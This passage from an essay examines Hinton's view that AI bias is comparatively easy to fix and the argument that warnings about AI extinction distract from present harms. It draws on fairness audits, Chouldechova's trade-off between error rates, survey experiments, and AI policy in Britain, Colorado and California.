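Hinton gave a second reason for worrying less about discrimination at the Collision technology conference in Toronto in June 2023. He called bias a current problem but "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things" (Hemmadi, 2023, *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*), because people can analyse and correct a system that learned from skewed data. He said the target should be a system "significantly less biased than what it's replacing", rather than one with no bias at all. He thought takeover was getting far too little attention, and said that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one trying to stop it taking over (Hall, 2023, *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'*).

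If Hinton is right about bias, that's a reason to worry less about it in the long run but also to spend money on it now, since a problem that is already hurting people and is cheap to fix is usually worth fixing.

His best evidence is that face-classification software made fewer errors on darker-skinned women after Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. That study tested the software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women, the worst in the original study, had fallen from 34.7% to 17%, Microsoft's from 20.8% to 1.5%, and that of the Chinese product Face++ from 34.5% to 4.1%.

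But Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft had shown that the engineering was manageable, but these two companies hadn't done the work, perhaps because nobody had publicly embarrassed them yet. Hinton's remark is mostly about the engineering, while people in AI ethics also worry about how to make companies do that work.

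Language models are harder to check because they do many different tasks. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned names suggesting a sex and race to about 361,000 CVs and had five models score them. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

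In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found a different pattern, in which models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Earlier tests had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate would remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best applicants, the bias returned, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates.

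They then found the patterns inside the models that represent race and gender and neutralised them, which kept the gaps below 2.5% in every setting they tried. This is the kind of correction Hinton had in mind, but it requires access to a model's inner workings, which an employer renting a closed model from OpenAI or Google doesn't have. A company that had relied on the earlier, simpler tests would have thought its model was already fair.

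Judging whether AI meets Hinton's target also requires knowing how biased employers already are. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. An and colleagues used a different measure, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models they tested were about as biased against Black men as the employers those models might replace, which would fall short of "significantly less biased".

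One of the Delphi experts raised a similar problem about medicine. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The expert suggested that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, and asked whether to compare that number with the deaths expected under the most likely alternative. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance won't cover, abandoning the formulas might not save them.

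### Choosing a measure of bias

Even when everyone knows what a system is replacing, "less biased" can mean several things, and some of them conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), in an equation that holds for any system that sorts people into two classes:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applicants it expects to default. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers it rejects, and the base rate (p) is the share of all applicants who would default. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of would-be defaulters the software approves.

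Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, with a base rate of default of 50% in the first and 20% in the second. The software seems to treat them alike, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the first group, it rejects 400 of the 500 defaulters. Since 80% of its rejections are right, it must also reject 100 of the 500 good borrowers, or 20%. In the second, it rejects 160 of the 200 defaulters and 40 of the 800 good borrowers, or 5%. A good borrower is therefore four times as likely to be rejected in the first group.

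The bank can close this gap only by creating another. If it raises the false positive rate in the second group to 20% and still catches 80% of defaulters there, it will reject 160 good borrowers along with 160 defaulters, so only half of its rejections will be correct. If it lowers the false positive rate in the first group to 5% and keeps 80% of its rejections correct, it will miss 400 of the 500 defaulters there. It can equalise all three measures only if both groups default at the same rate or the software never wrongly rejects anyone.

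American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and there has been a long public argument about whether it is biased. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who didn't go on to reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9% of Black people as higher risk, against 23.5% of white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both were largely right, which was possible because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Those rates also depend on whom the police arrest, so they may themselves reflect discrimination.

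Hinton's target has the same problem. Suppose the bank's human loan officers turned down 80% of would-be defaulters and 20% of good borrowers in both groups, and their rejections were right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. The software is less biased than the officers if we compare how often rejections are right, but more biased if we compare how often good borrowers are turned down. It also turns down fewer good borrowers in the second group and no more in the first, so a bank could reasonably prefer it. A good borrower in the first group could just as reasonably object that all of the improvement went to the other group.

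## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination

Many of Hinton's critics also argue that talking about extinction leaves less attention and money for people AI is already harming. They could be right even if takeover is the more serious threat, because a true warning can still draw people away from other work.

Whittaker told Fast Company in May 2023 that fear of superintelligent machines was "distracting us from what's real on the ground". The next month the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). They argued that the doomsday story encourages countries to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for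 regulation. They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Buolamwini wrote that autumn that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had suggested in Noema that this might happen because attention is finite and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. That's plausible, but it leaves open where the attention comes from. Someone who reads about AI takeover may read less about football rather than less about discrimination, or may get interested in AI and go on to read about wrongful arrests.

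### The premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

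The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

They find little evidence for the first premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear of extinction and the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment between 2022 and 2023. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. Companies also have to deal with present harms that embarrass them. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

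They reject the second premise because attention and money needn't be zero-sum. New investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm, and rules against present harms may also reduce existential risk. They grant that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might do nothing to stop a takeover. But they call the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but his employer has an interest in the answer. The paper is also better at showing that the critics haven't proved their case than at showing that they're wrong. If nobody has measured whether talk of extinction shifts funding, we can't rule out that it does.

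Later events have weakened the political examples that Swoboda and colleagues gave. They pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud, and to California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill on catastrophic risk. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month their paper came out, and Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk that September.

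### What headlines do to people's opinions

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

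One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact would be.

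| Effect of the existential headlines | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

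The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one rating did. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The P value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, was 0.051 after adjustment for the number of tests, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

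Study 3 didn't reproduce this result, which is a better reason to doubt it than its missing the conventional threshold for statistical significance by a thousandth. Calculated from the published figures, the plausible range for the effect in Study 3 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely. But the studies weren't identical. Half the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American, and each person in Study 2 rated only one statement of each kind. A small distraction effect, or one confined to Britain, could still exist.

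Participants also disagreed with Hinton. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, which is reasonable. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. This may be partly because the scale, like the Delphi study's, can't show how much worse one disaster is than another. It may also be because many people hear "existential risk" as one more worrying thing about AI.

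Other surveys also suggest that extinction isn't what bothers people most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The survey didn't test messages about bias, but messages about inequality also did poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people against AI risks, including extinction, so they presumably didn't welcome the result. If talk of extinction hardly moves the public, it probably isn't reducing their concern for victims of discrimination.

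### Opinions and budgets

A participant can give both discrimination and extinction a nine, but a foundation with $10 million can't give $9 million to each. A legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, and a doctoral student usually picks one subject. The distraction argument is mostly about choices like these, made by a fairly small number of people who have been hearing about extinction for years. We can't learn much about how those people choose by showing five headlines to members of the public.

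Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, had once made the distraction argument. When the paper came out, he distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He said he had been wrong about both. Since Biden's order, he said, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work, though they were reluctant to cooperate.

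Some early figures on attention and funding support him. As Swoboda and colleagues note, interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, and funding continued. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the warnings than before. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

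This makes a collapse in support for AI ethics very unlikely, at least in 2023, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so some of that money may have been planned before Hinton left Google. ChatGPT also made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, and interest in discrimination might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

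### Two communities that rarely write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, see the distraction argument as one reason the safety and ethics research communities keep apart. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of the co-author links in these papers were between researchers in the same community.

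They also counted the co-authorship steps between safety researchers and ethics researchers. They could connect only 16.9% of these pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. So the divide is real, though that gap isn't enormous. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, which also suggests the communities overlap more than the 83.1% figure implies.

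But separation between the two fields isn't evidence that safety research is crowding out ethics research. Two fields can both grow with little collaboration, and one can take the other's funding even when their researchers work closely together. To show crowding out, someone would need to find ethics projects that lost money or people because safety projects gained them.

The paper counts are slightly more relevant. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. So safety papers didn't outnumber ethics papers at these conferences, although three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI, and the count leaves out company reports and preprints. We also can't tell from the count how many ethics papers people would have written without extinction warnings.

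### The UK's AI Safety Institute

The most promising example for the distraction argument comes from Britain. When the government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study "the most serious risks posed by the technology".

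That wording is close to Hinton's on CNN. Ministers ranked harms by seriousness, put bias lower down, and used the ranking to decide what a public body would work on. Hinton's critics had feared that people would use his ranking this way. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with harms such as bias (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

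Most of the risks that replaced bias, though, were not extinction risks. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and focused mainly on national security, crime and economic growth. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* likewise described a turn towards defence and national security.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, did mention loss of control ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. So worry about takeover may have played some part, but he raised it only at the end of a letter that was mostly about weapons and crime.

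The timing also counts against the distraction argument. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, yet the institute it founded that month had bias in its remit. The government removed bias from the remit in 2025, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives. Days earlier, policymakers at a summit in Paris had moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. A change of government and a new concern with security and growth explain the removal better than fear of extinction does.

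It's harder to say how much protection people lost. Kyle said his department was still working on bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. He gave no figures for money or staff before and after the change, which would show whether that was an adequate replacement. The institute never had the power to take enforcement action against biased systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still can't compel companies even to share their models. Britain's Equality Act bans discrimination whether or not an employer uses software.

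Loss of control has since moved up the British government's agenda. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027 and that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Loss of control could now compete with bias for ministers' time, which it didn't do in early 2025.

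### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado lost more legal protection than Britain did. In May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, it passed a law requiring companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027.

EPIC, an American privacy group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that Colorado legislators removed the duty of care and the requirement that companies using these systems run risk-management programmes. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that they also dropped bias audits.

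Colorado's new law still offers some protection. Companies will have to give people satisfactory explanations of decisions made with AI, and developers and users can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). These rules mostly help people after a system has treated them badly. The old law would have made companies look for discrimination first, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face-classification software.

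Talk of extinction seems to have had nothing to do with what happened to Colorado's law. Polis had reservations when he signed the original law, and he pressed legislators for two years to revise it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that technology companies warned that the law's requirements would drive business out of the state. The US Justice Department also challenged one of its provisions. Cost to business and federal pressure are enough to explain the outcome. Someone could argue that campaigners would have defended the law better if extinction hadn't occupied so many people in AI policy, but they would need to name campaigners who stopped defending the law to work on extinction.

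### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the kind of law Hinton's critics worried about, because it addresses catastrophic risks but has no rules against discrimination. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage those risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers.

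It's also hard to find any protection against discrimination that Californians lost because of SB 53. Two days after Newsom signed it, California's Civil Rights Council brought in regulations against discrimination by automated systems in hiring and other employment decisions, so the state strengthened both kinds of protection in the same week. This doesn't prove that a legislature always has time for both, because an agency wrote the employment rules and legislators wrote SB 53.

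Both causes also met resistance from industry. When Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he said it could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation. Companies made similar complaints about Colorado's law. People who want rules on discrimination or on takeover therefore often have the same opponents, which gives the two groups a reason to work together.

In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed a letter to the Senate alongside Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which usually campaign on democracy and consumer protection. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories ask for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI. The letter is about catastrophic risk and doesn't mention discrimination, so a critic could see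 the consumer groups as giving their time to someone else's cause. But the signatories also ask Congress to let states pass rules stricter than the federal ones, and a state would need that freedom to restore what Colorado repealed.
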